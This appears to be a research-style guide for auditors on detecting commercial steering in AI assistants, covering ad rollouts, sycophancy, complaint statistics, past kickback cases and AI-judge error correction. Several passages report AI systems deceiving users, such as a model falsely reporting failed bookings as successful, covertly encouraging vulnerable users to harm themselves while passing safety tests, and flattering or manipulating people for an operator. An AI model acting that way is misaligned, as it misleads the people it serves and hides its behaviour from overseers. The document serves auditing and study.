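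| Countries | Announced | Advertising began |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 January | 9 February |
| Australia, Canada, New Zealand | 26 March | 16 April |
| United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan, South Korea | 7 May | By 11 August |
| 31 European countries | 18 August | Week of 24 August |
| 26 more countries | 21 October | From 21 October |

These launches add up to 66 countries, but CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* reports a total of 89. The auditor would have to find out when ads started in the other 23 countries before using those countries on either side of a comparison.

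For the April launch, the auditor could compare Canada with Germany, which had no advertising until late August:

estimate = (change in Free − change in Plus, Canada) − (change in Free − change in Plus, Germany)

This triple difference removes the effects of anything that affects the Free tier in both countries, such as a new model, and anything that affects a brand throughout Canada, such as a price cut. It assumes that, without advertising, the gap between Free and Plus would have changed by the same amount in both countries. The requests should be about products sold in both countries. According to *Communicate*, early advertisements generally promoted advertisers rather than individual products, so the auditor should count the names of companies and shops as well as products.

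Countries that already have advertising make bad controls. Suppose advertising adds 2 points to a brand's share in Germany during its first months, while its effect in the United States grows from 3 points to 5. Both shares rise by 2 points, so subtracting one rise from the other gives an estimated effect of zero in Germany. The auditor should use only countries without advertising as controls. Many remain, since OpenAI's Go plan had launched in 171 countries by January (*Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, 2026).

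Comparing tiers within one country became riskier in October. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record that paid tiers began moving to GPT-6 Sol on 7 October, and that Free and Go would start moving to GPT-6 Luna a day later. The update also let ChatGPT include side-by-side comparisons and other visual elements in its replies, which could change how many brands it names. Advertising reached the 26 new countries two weeks afterwards. An auditor who compared tiers using September as the baseline would mistake any difference between the effects of the two new models for an effect of advertising. Starting the baseline after the update leaves less than two weeks of data before advertising began. Comparing Free accounts in countries with and without advertising is safer, and works even when a model update arrives on the same day as the advertisements, provided the update reaches both groups of countries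 at the same time.

Anticipation causes the opposite error. OpenAI announced its advertising plans 24 days before the American launch on 9 February, and could have altered the answers before then. If 2 of an eventual 3 points of distortion were already present at launch, a comparison around that date would find only 1. Ending the baseline before the announcement helps, although OpenAI must have made its plans even earlier. The auditor should therefore plot the whole series and look for early changes that appear only in the tiers about to carry advertising.

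A gradual rollout makes the estimated effect too small when the sample includes accounts that don't have advertisements yet. OpenAI described the February launch as a test, and in March, Digital Watch's *ChatGPT ads rollout begins for free and Go users in US* reported that the rollout to those tiers would begin "in the coming weeks". If only a quarter of the auditor's accounts were eligible for advertisements at first, an effect of 3 points on those accounts would average 0.75 points across the whole sample. The auditor can record which accounts receive advertisements and divide 0.75 by 0.25 to recover the 3 points, as long as the other accounts' answers did not change.

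Advertisements can also cause users to change tier. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* predicts that 6% will move to a paid tier. Suppose the partner brand appears in 18% of replies to all Free users but in only 10% of replies to those who leave. Their departure raises the average for the remaining users to 18.5%, although nobody's advice has changed. Auditors who rely on real conversations can avoid this problem by following the same people and counting each of them in the tier where they started. They can also use test accounts, whose tier they control.

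Auditors could also run a better experiment with test accounts. In February, OpenAI announced that Free users could turn advertisements off in exchange for fewer daily messages. People who accept that offer may differ from those who don't, but an auditor could choose at random which test accounts accept it. Both groups would then have the same country, tier and date, and the same model unless OpenAI assigns models by advertising status. A difference in recommendations between the groups would contradict OpenAI's promise that advertisements do not influence answers. Finding no difference would be less conclusive, because any bias trained into the shared model would affect both groups.

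Release notes omit some model changes and describe others in too little detail. To detect these changes, an auditor could send ChatGPT a fixed set of unrelated questions every day, such as puzzles and requests for short essays. If the style or accuracy of the answers shifts suddenly, the model has probably changed, and the auditor should distrust any jump in recommendations at the same time. This test might miss a small change, so the developer's version log would be better evidence. Querying a fixed version through the API is not a substitute for testing ChatGPT itself, because, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn, API results describe only the API.

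### When the training reward changes

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered ChatGPT's users, then withdrew it within days. The update had changed the model's incentives by adding a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company also says there that it expected the update to be subtle, did not announce it proactively and included too little about the changes in its release notes.

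The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. An auditor who sampled ChatGPT every Wednesday would have tested it on 23 and 30 April and missed the whole episode.

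Introducing a change and then reversing it usually gives better evidence than a single change, because a coincidence would have to happen twice. But OpenAI's reversal does not isolate the effect of the new reward, because the update also changed memory and the freshness of the data, and the rollback removed everything together. OpenAI's early assessment was that changes that had looked beneficial separately may have combined to cause the problem by weakening the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. There was also a new system prompt, so any improvement on Monday could have come from the prompt or from the older model.

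Before the launch, OpenAI had run a more careful comparison, an A/B test in which it gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their preferences between replies and their patterns of use. The users seemed to like the model. Automated tests generally looked good too, but none of the tests required for launch measured flattery. OpenAI released the model even though some expert testers said it felt slightly off.

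The A/B test failed because it measured approval, which was what the new reward encouraged. Difference-in-differences would fail in the same way if the outcome were user ratings, however well the auditor matched the groups. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That might reduce flattery that people tire of, but it would still reward approval.

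Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) deliberately produced a more extreme version of the problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained for safety, on ratings from users simulated by other models. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. For example, the model learned to report failed flight bookings as successful, because users gave it bad ratings when it reported the failure.

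In a simulated therapy service, only 2% of users tended to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from clues in their descriptions and encouraged them in behaviour such as drug abuse, while responding appropriately to the other 98%. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity found no difference from the original model.

Suppose the rate of harmful replies to the 2% of users who were vulnerable had risen from zero to 80%. The average across all users would have risen by only 1.6 points, which an auditor might dismiss as noise. Comparing the change among vulnerable users with the change among everyone else would have given an estimate of 80 points. But the auditor would need to know which users to separate, and in a real service the model might respond to clues that nobody had thought to check.

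Attempts to prevent the behaviour sometimes made it harder to detect. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data, even when they made up 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy service but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. When Williams and colleagues used another model to filter out harmful conversations before training, the booking assistant tried to talk users out of travelling instead of lying about failed bookings, so an auditor who counted only false statements would have recorded an improvement.

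These were early experiments on small models, with no real users. Later work supports the general mechanism, though not necessarily the targeting of a small minority. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how the mechanism can arise even with paid raters. If raters tend to prefer agreement, the model that scores replies learns to score agreement highly, and further training against those scores can amplify it. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots in public use, found predicted thumbs-up ratings unsuitable as a direct training reward. Users often ignored clarifying questions and rated only the final answer, so the predictions favoured long answers over questions. They also tended to give a thumbs-up as they said goodbye, which rewarded flattery. After a failed experiment, the developers used the predictions only as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies.

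An auditor who learns that a developer has begun training directly on ratings could check whether its assistant asks fewer clarifying questions and flatters users more near the end of conversations. Asking fewer questions would affect the bank assistant's advice, because the assistant cannot take a customer's overdrafts into account if it never learns about them.

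## Complaints and records of harm

A customer who suspects that an assistant recommended Northgate for its fee can complain. One complaint proves little, but an auditor can look for patterns across thousands. Complaints cost little to collect and come from real users of live services. However, advice is often a credence good, meaning that customers struggle to judge its quality even after using it, and people rarely complain about a bias they haven't noticed.

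### Whether people notice

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured how often people notice. In two experiments with methods and predictions registered in advance, they asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Some used a search engine, and others used a chat assistant running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored", so readers unaffected by promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

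Afterwards, the researchers asked readers whether the system had seemed biased and, if so, which books it had favoured. A reader's accuracy is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. The table gives the average across readers.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Readers who chose one | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
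| Assistant displayed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant had instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same instructions, plus a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant had instructions to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Only 22.3% of readers who used the persuading assistant and 14.6% of those who used the covert one reported any bias. Readers who noticed the persuading assistant's bias were right about which books it favoured 80.1% of the time.

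Suspicion was a poor guide to how much a system influenced people. The published figures imply that about 12% of the search engine's users suspected bias, although the search engine barely affected their choices and they mostly named the wrong books. If one in 1,000 suspicious users complained, a million users of the covert assistant would file about 146 complaints and a million users of the search engine about 120. An auditor would see little difference between these counts, even though the assistant's users chose sponsored books nearly twice as often.

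An operator that discloses its promotions may receive more complaints than one that hides them, since accuracy was almost four times as high with labels and a warning as with covert persuasion.

The assistants' methods help explain why so few people noticed. Besides praising sponsored books, the assistants described other books flatly or added warnings about them. A reader might object to an exaggerated claim but is unlikely to complain that another book's description was dull. The flat descriptions and warnings had the strongest association with readers choosing a sponsored book, although the researchers did not vary them experimentally.

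Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, found more awareness when the bad options were worse. They gave 233 people invented financial or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product that did not exist. Participants talked to either a neutral assistant or one with a hidden objective. In the financial problems, people who talked to an assistant with a hidden objective moved to a harmful option in about 60% of cases. The rate for the neutral assistant was 28% in the paper's results section but 36% in its abstract.

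Most people still found the manipulative assistants helpful. In the financial problems, 98% of users said this of the neutral assistant, compared with 87% for an assistant with only a hidden objective and 79% for one that also had a list of psychological tactics. Ulterior motives were mentioned without prompting by 13% of users of the assistant with only a hidden objective, 29% of users of the one with added tactics, and no users of the neutral assistant. Unprompted comments can therefore contain evidence of manipulation, but people will probably spot a fictitious product more easily than a slightly inferior bank account.

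People who notice an AI assistant's flattery may still trust it, which leaves them little reason to complain. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with an AI adviser, with another person or not at all. They rated the AI advisers as more sycophantic than the human ones, but also as more trustworthy.

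### Comparing one assistant's complaints with others'

Drug regulators have a similar problem. They receive reports of suspected side effects, but often don't know how many patients took the drug or how many side effects went unreported. To work around this, they use disproportionality analysis, which means checking whether a side effect makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug.

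An auditor can do the same with complaints about AI assistants. Suppose a consumer agency has received these complaints:

| | Allege product-pushing | Other complaints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other assistants | 60 | 5,940 | 6,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio divides the share for Assistant A by the share for the others:

(30/1,000) / (60/6,000) = 3% / 1% = 3

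An approximate 95% confidence interval comes from the logarithm of the ratio:

exp(ln 3 ± 1.96 × √(1/30 − 1/1,000 + 1/60 − 1/6,000)) ≈ 1.9 to 4.6

Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the difference. A common rule of thumb in drug safety is that a ratio is worth investigating if it is at least 2, comes from at least three reports, and passes a statistical test.

The ratio does not mean that Assistant A pushes products three times as often, or harms three times as many people. If it has 10 million users and the other assistants have 20 million between them, each group produces three complaints about product-pushing per million users. The ratio is 3 only because Assistant A's users complain less about everything else. If an outage at Assistant A prompted 2,000 more complaints, the ratio would fall to 1 without any change in the assistant's advice.

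Publicity can produce a high ratio too. If 20 of the 30 complaints arrived just after a newspaper accused Assistant A of taking commissions, removing them would lower the ratio to about 1. That might overcorrect, since the article may have helped some users recognise a real problem. An auditor can calculate separate ratios for complaints about advice given before the article and advice given after it, but the article may have influenced both groups of complaints.

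The assistants may also serve different users. Suppose 600 of Assistant A's complaints and 1,200 of the other assistants' complaints concern shopping, and these include all the complaints about product-pushing. Product-pushing then accounts for 5% of shopping complaints in both groups (30/600 for Assistant A and 60/1,200 for the others), so the apparent excess disappears when only shopping complaints are compared.

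Duplicates are easier to deal with. If one customer filed ten of the 30 complaints through different channels, counting that customer once lowers the ratio to 2.1. The auditor should also look for identical wording, which may indicate an organised campaign.

A high ratio is a good reason to run a paired test on the requests and products that the complaints describe. A low ratio is much weaker evidence that an assistant is unbiased, because the covert assistant in the book experiment would probably have produced a low ratio too.

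### Detecting a rise over time

The proportional reporting ratio combines all the complaints from a period, so a recent increase may be hard to see. A cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, can detect a small but persistent rise by adding up each week's excess:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the number of complaints in week t, and k is a reference value slightly above the normal weekly number. The total S starts at zero and cannot fall below it, so a month with few complaints does not hide a later rise. The auditor investigates when S exceeds a chosen threshold h.

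Suppose Assistant A normally receives 10 complaints a week about product-pushing, and the auditor wants to detect a rise to about 14. A suitable value for k is 12, halfway between the two, and the auditor sets h at 10.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 9 | 12 | 10 | 14 | 13 | 15 | 12 | 16 | 14 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 12 |

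The chart raises an alarm in week 9 because it adds up the excess complaints from the last six weeks, which average 14 a week. No single week is remarkable, since random variation around an average of ten would produce 16 or more complaints in about one week in 20. With these settings, random variation would cause a false alarm only once every few years. A lower threshold would catch a real rise sooner but cause more false alarms.

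The calculation assumes that the normal number of complaints stays at ten a week. If Assistant A gains 40% more users, complaints will rise to 14 a week even if its advice stays the same. An auditor who knows the number of users can raise the expected count and k in proportion. Without that number, the auditor can track product-pushing complaints as a share of all complaints, although a surge of complaints about an outage would lower that share.

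TechCentral.ie's *UK research reveals how AI chatbots are increasingly ignoring human instructions* (2026) describes research by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience that counted nearly 700 real-world cases of AI systems disobeying or deceiving people between October and March, and found a fivefold increase over the period. A cumulative-sum chart would have raised an alarm, but the count alone does not show whether the increase came from worse behaviour, wider use or greater interest in reporting such cases.

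### Where complaints go

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission collects reports of fraud and unfair business practices, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau handles complaints about financial companies. These systems work best when a customer can name a company and describe a loss. Someone who bought a mediocre drill on an assistant's advice will probably complain about the drill's maker or the shop, so the assistant may not appear in the record.

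The AI Incident Database and the incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development are public databases that draw heavily on news reports. They are useful for finding serious events, such as an injury or a large fraud, but less useful for finding subtle bias. If an assistant recommends a slightly worse bank account to 5% more customers, nobody can identify a particular victim and a journalist has little to report.

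Ratings inside an app are the records most directly tied to the advice, because the company can link each one to a conversation. But outsiders usually cannot see them, and a thumbs-down does not distinguish bias from a factual error or an unwelcome tone. Approval is no more reliable as a guide, since users seemed to like the flattering version of GPT-4o before OpenAI released it.

No major public channel appears to have a category for suspected commercial steering. An auditor can search the written complaints for phrases such as "kept pushing", but this finds only people who noticed the steering and chose to mention it. A simple improvement would be to ask everyone who complains about advice whether the assistant seemed to favour a product for reasons other than their needs. The form could also record the request, the recommended option, the date of the conversation and whether the person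 had seen news coverage of the issue. Auditors could then calculate a reporting ratio and check it for some of the errors described above.

### Money, returns and wellbeing

Outcomes can reveal harm that users have not noticed, but product returns may be no more informative than complaints. Salvi and colleagues let readers exchange their chosen book for a $1 bonus. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear difference between groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three groups that used a persuading assistant, compared with 1.2 points in the search group.

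This result partly reflects the experiment's design. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random from each search's results, so on average they should have been about as suitable as the rest. In a real market, a seller might pay for promotion because its product is worse or more expensive, and returns might then rise.

Financial losses can also be too small for each client to notice. Suppose an automated adviser puts an extra 5% of a client's £20,000 into cash that earns 4 percentage points a year less than the client's other investments. The client loses £40 a year, but their balance may still be growing. Across a million such clients, the loss is £40 million a year. An auditor could find it by comparing returns with those of a suitable alternative, even if no client complained.

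Wellbeing is harder to measure, and a bad outcome after a conversation does not show that the advice caused it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at the UK AI Security Institute with 2,302 people. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed personal problems reported following the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, which had also received suggestions from the model.

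The personal advice had no lasting benefit over talking about hobbies, which is what the control group did. People who had discussed problems felt slightly worse than the control group immediately afterwards, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. In every group, including the control group, about 6% to 8% of participants moved from below to above a clinical threshold for depression or anxiety. Without a control group, an auditor might have attributed the cases among people who had received advice to bad advice.

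The trial suggests that people may act on distorted advice even when much is at stake, because more than 60% reported following high-stakes advice. However, it did not test a commercial incentive, and the researchers filtered out potentially harmful replies before participants saw them. Participants may also have overstated the assistant's influence, since people can misremember or say what they think researchers want to hear. When Maier and colleagues measured donation decisions instead of relying on self-reports, talking to an AI adviser made no detectable difference.

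Outcomes also depend on how people use the advice. The University of Oxford reported in February 2026 that members of the public who used language models for medical decisions did no better than people using traditional methods, although such models excel at standardised medical tests. To attribute a poor outcome to an incentive, an auditor therefore needs either users randomly assigned to an assistant with or without the incentive, or the stronger assumptions of the outcome test.

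### Schwab's robo-adviser

Two older cases, neither involving a language model, show how distorted automated advice has come to light. In both, a company profited from recommendations that its customers had reason to think were impartial.

In June 2022, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged three Charles Schwab subsidiaries over Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, a robo-adviser (a program that chooses and manages a client's investments). According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab's own analyses showed that the cash in clients' portfolios would lower their returns under most market conditions without lowering their risk. Schwab moved the cash to its affiliated bank, lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients. The subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million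 without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

In February 2015, the month before the service launched, the trade publication RIABiz quoted a brochure in which Schwab acknowledged the conflict of interest. Schwab also explained there that most of the robo-adviser's strategies held more cash than similar strategies in its managed accounts. Outsiders could therefore use the managed accounts as a rough baseline, though the amounts may have differed for other reasons. They did not have Schwab's analysis of what the cash would cost clients.

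Some clients brought a class action alleging that Schwab had put too much of their money in cash, but a judge dismissed it on 7 June 2022 (ThinkAdvisor, 2022). The SEC announced its settlement six days later. It said that staff who had examined the Schwab companies contributed to the investigation, and it did not mention a customer complaint.

### Practice Fusion's prescribing alerts

Practice Fusion gave doctors free software for keeping patients' records and earned money from drug companies that sponsored alerts in it. In a settlement that the US Department of Justice announced in January 2020, the company admitted taking a kickback of nearly $1 million from an opioid manufacturer for an alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. These drugs are highly addictive, and doctors should prescribe them only in limited circumstances. The Department of Justice's *Electronic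 Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* also describes allegations about thirteen other sponsored alerts.

The alert prompted doctors to assess a patient's pain and listed possible treatments, including opioids, with no discussion of which were medically appropriate. It did not promote a particular brand. In the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), the company admits that marketing staff influenced the design. For example, the manufacturer's director of electronic marketing proposed a box for doctors to tick when they started a patient on an extended-release opioid, believing it would lead them to reconsider the treatment.

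Before selling the alert, Practice Fusion used an internal model to predict that it would bring the manufacturer 2,777 more patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in additional opioid revenue. An employee told colleagues to leave the expected return out of the written proposal and explain it to the client in person. The company also planned to measure how many patients switched from immediate-release to extended-release opioids.

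Individual doctors would have struggled to detect an effect of that size. Pain News Network's *Healthcare Technology Vendor Took Kickbacks to Promote Rx Opioids* reports that, according to prosecutors, the alert appeared 230 million times between 2016 and 2019. If the company's forecast was correct, there was one additional patient for roughly every 83,000 alerts. The comparison is crude because the forecast covered two years and many alerts concerned the same patients, but almost none of the alerts a doctor saw would have changed the prescription.

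The Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020) reports that in 2017 researchers from Practice Fusion and the drug company Purdue publicly described a study of a tool with features identical to this tool's. The study tested pain alerts for about 13 million patients over a year. The settlement did not name the manufacturer, but unnamed sources told Reuters that it was Purdue. Practice Fusion admitted that it had included a study in its proposal partly to make the deal look like a legitimate medical project.

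Practice Fusion did not report its own conduct. The Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020) records that the company repeatedly told the government it had found nothing troubling, even after prosecutors had demanded documents about the manufacturer. In November 2018, prosecutors told the company that they did not consider it cooperative, then pursued part of the investigation covertly. The company began to cooperate only after prosecutors told it in spring 2019 that they were ready to bring charges.

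How the investigation began is less clear. In *US attorney announces $145M settlement in opioid case*, Ring (2020) reports that Christina Nolan, the US attorney for Vermont, said her office's investigators had discovered the case but did not say how. A complaint may have prompted them, though the official accounts don't mention one. The investigators already knew the industry, because in 2017 the same office had settled a case against another medical software company, eClinicalWorks, partly over kickbacks to customers who promoted its products.

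The settlement required Practice Fusion to publish the underlying documents, and the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Vermont links to more than 400 of them in *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay Largest Criminal Fine in Vermont History*. An investigator who can demand records from an AI company should look for the same kinds of evidence, especially forecasts of what a commission or sponsored placement would earn and any later measurements of its effect. A company that sells influence over recommendations has good reason to estimate the size of that influence.

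## Estimating prevalence from conversation records

An auditor who obtains an AI company's records may receive millions of conversations, far more than anyone could read. A classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, can process all of them. Auditors often use a language model, known as an AI judge, as the classifier. It will misclassify many individual replies, but an auditor who knows how often it errs can still estimate how common a given kind of reply is.

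A classifier cannot find distortion in a single reply, so it has to look for a visible sign. A text search is enough to count how often the bank assistant names Northgate. A classifier is useful for signs that depend on meaning, such as a reply that pushes Northgate on a customer whose stated needs point to a different account. Such replies are called "steering replies" in the examples below. Their prevalence is their true share of all replies, and an auditor can compare it between an assistant with a fee and one without.

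Two numbers describe how reliable the classifier is. Sensitivity is the share of steering replies that it flags, and specificity is the share of other replies that it correctly leaves alone. With a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 95% and a true prevalence of 1%, a batch of 100,000 replies would on average give these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering replies | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
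| Other replies | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,750 | 94,250 | 100,000 |

The classifier flags 5.75% of the replies, but only 800 of its 5,750 flags, or about 14%, are correct. It wrongly flags only one harmless reply in 20, but harmless replies outnumber steering replies by 99 to 1.

### Correcting the count

The flagged rate combines correct flags and false alarms:

flagged rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

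Solving for prevalence gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

prevalence = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the bank assistant this is (0.0575 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.0075/0.75, which recovers the true 1%. If the flagged rate later rises to 6.5%, the corrected prevalence is 0.015/0.75, or 2%. Steering has doubled, although the flagged rate has grown by only 13%. An auditor who watched only the raw rate might have dismissed the rise, because most of the flags were false alarms before and after it.

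*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the raw rate is too high when the true rate is low and too low when the true rate is high. For this classifier, false positives and false negatives cancel out at a prevalence of 20%. At a prevalence of 50%, it would flag only 42.5% of replies.

A very cautious classifier undercounts at almost any prevalence. *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (Pi, Becker and Bettison, 2025) reports a small experiment with simulated users in which a detector almost never flagged a harmless assistant but missed 73% of the manipulative ones on average. If 10% of assistants were manipulative, that detector would flag about 2.7% of all assistants.

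### Half a point of specificity

The corrected estimate is only as accurate as the two error rates used to calculate it. If the bank classifier's specificity is 95.5% rather than 95%, the same flagged rate of 5.75% gives 0.0125/0.755, or about 1.7%, which is two-thirds higher than the original estimate of 1%. Sensitivity matters much less here. Lowering it from 80% to 70% would raise the estimate only from 1% to about 1.2%, because there are few steering replies to miss.

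With a specificity of 94%, the formula gives −0.3%. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains that an impossible value like this can arise when the assumed error rates don't apply to the data. Sampling error can also produce one.

Auditors usually estimate the classifier's error rates by comparing its output with human labels on a validation sample. If that sample contains 1,000 harmless replies, the measured specificity has a margin of error of about 1.4 points, and the corrected prevalence is 1% plus or minus about 1.8 points. Running the classifier on millions more conversations would barely narrow the second margin. To reduce it to half a point, people would have to label about 13,000 harmless replies.

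In a medical example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa tested positive on a rapid HIV test, or 5.3%. After correction, the estimate fell to 2.4%, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty came from the test's specificity, which an earlier validation study had measured on only 32 people without HIV.

Common behaviour is easier to measure because the same margin of error matters less. If the classifier flagged 27.5% of a very large batch of replies, the corrected prevalence would be 30%. With 1,000 labelled steering replies and 1,000 labelled harmless ones, the margin of error would be about 1.6 points, which is small compared with 30% but larger than a true prevalence of 1%.

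A lower bound takes less work to estimate. If people check 500 randomly chosen flags and find that 14% are right, with a margin of 3 points, then steering replies make up at least about 0.8% of all replies (14% of the 5.75% that were flagged), plus or minus 0.2 points. This estimate doesn't depend on an assumed specificity. It leaves out the steering replies that the classifier missed, so the true prevalence is probably higher.

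Changes in prevalence are also easier to measure than its level, provided the classifier's error rates stay the same. If specificity was 95.5% throughout, the rise in flags from 5.75% to 6.5% means prevalence rose from about 1.7% to 2.6%. The increase is still about 1 point, but it is no longer a doubling.

### Why a new model needs a new validation

The classifier's error rates may change when a developer updates the assistant. A new model might write warmer or more emphatic replies that the classifier mistakes for sales pressure. If specificity fell from 95% to about 94.2%, the flagged rate would rise from 5.75% to 6.5% with no increase in steering. An auditor who kept using the old error rates would report that steering had doubled.

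Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that correcting an AI judge's verdicts can make an estimate much worse. He used AI judges to compare two models' answers to biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction with one set of error rates for both models increased that false deficit to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero by a wide margin.

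The correction made the result worse because the judge was much less reliable on Gemma's answers than on Qwen's. Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. It was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. The correction divides by J, so a small J greatly magnifies any error in the assumed rates.

Lee and colleagues are more optimistic about reusing error rates. They show that the correction stays valid when the mix of good and bad replies changes, as long as the judge treats each kind of reply as it did before. Fiedler's results are consistent with this but suggest that the condition can easily fail when a different model writes the replies. A shared correction can also mislead even when the error rates look similar. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the judge's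 J did not differ clearly between them, yet the shared correction made Gemma appear clearly worse, by 8.9 points.

Fiedler's experiment concerned right and wrong answers, not commercial steering. Results on detecting advertisements are more mixed. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) trained detectors on AI replies with and without inserted advertisements, then changed the model that wrote the advertisements, their style, or both. Detectors that locate the advertised product in the text remained largely reliable, while simpler ones that could run on a user's own device did not. The new tests replaced the 1,904 replies that contained advertisements, so they give better evidence about missed advertisements than about false alarms on a new model's ordinary replies, although false alarms matter more when the behaviour is rare.

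People should label a fresh sample of replies after every update to the assistant, and the auditor should recalculate both error rates before comparing prevalence before and after the update. An update to the AI judge requires less work because the auditor can run the new judge on replies that people have already labelled.

### AI judges and rare behaviour

Measured error rates for AI judges are often higher than those in the bank example. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, tested eleven judges on ten kinds of covert influence, including commercial manipulation. They had induced the behaviour in two small models, so they knew which replies contained it. Given a description of the kind of influence to look for, GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged 10% of harmless replies and missed 12% of manipulative ones. Given only a general request to find manipulation, it wrongly flagged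 19% and missed 20%.

The table gives results for four judges with the general request. The last column applies the published error rates to a population in which 1% of replies are manipulative.

| Judge | Harmless replies flagged | Manipulative replies missed | Flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 19% | 20% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10% | 27% | 7% |
| o3 | 3% | 52% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 66% | 2% | 1.5% |

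Half of the test replies were manipulative, which made the judges look far more useful than they would be in practice. The test was also easier than a real audit because each reply stood alone and any manipulation was overt. Srivastav and colleagues found no consistent benefit from newer models or from models that reason before answering.

Srivastav and colleagues conclude that current methods cannot reliably identify covert influence in deployed models when it is rare. This is a strong argument against acting on single flags but a weaker one against estimating a rate, which does not require most flags to be right. They leave audits across many interactions to future work.

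A judge that misses many cases may still estimate a rate more precisely than one that catches nearly all of them, if it raises fewer false alarms. Claude Opus 4 missed almost no manipulation, but if 1% of replies were manipulative, its false alarms would far outnumber its correct detections. If an auditor knew each judge's error rates exactly and ran each on 10,000 replies, the margin of error would be about 2.9 percentage points with Claude Opus 4 and 0.8 with o3, which missed half the manipulation.

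### Detecting a hidden operator goal

*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of what conversation records can reveal about an operator. It examines assistants that pursue an operator's goal by exploiting a weakness the customer has disclosed. In one example, an airline passenger who is short of money asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a goal, the assistant recommended the refund in all 20 samples. With the goal of promoting the voucher, it recommended the voucher and cited the passenger's lack of money as the reason.

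The researchers wrote 540 everyday decisions, each with two options, in twelve areas such as health, insurance and travel. They asked each of 15 models to make each decision 20 times with no operator goal, and kept a decision only if the model clearly preferred one option. They then made the other option the operator's goal, so a rise in recommendations of that option could not come from the model's own preference.

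Each customer message included a sentence disclosing distress, lack of money, lack of knowledge or having nobody to talk to. A matched message replaced that sentence with its opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." The models answered both versions with no goal and with four forms of goal, which produced 619,600 replies. Two AI judges labelled every reply. Two people checked a sample of 300, and where they agreed with each other, the judges' shared verdict matched theirs 96% of the time.

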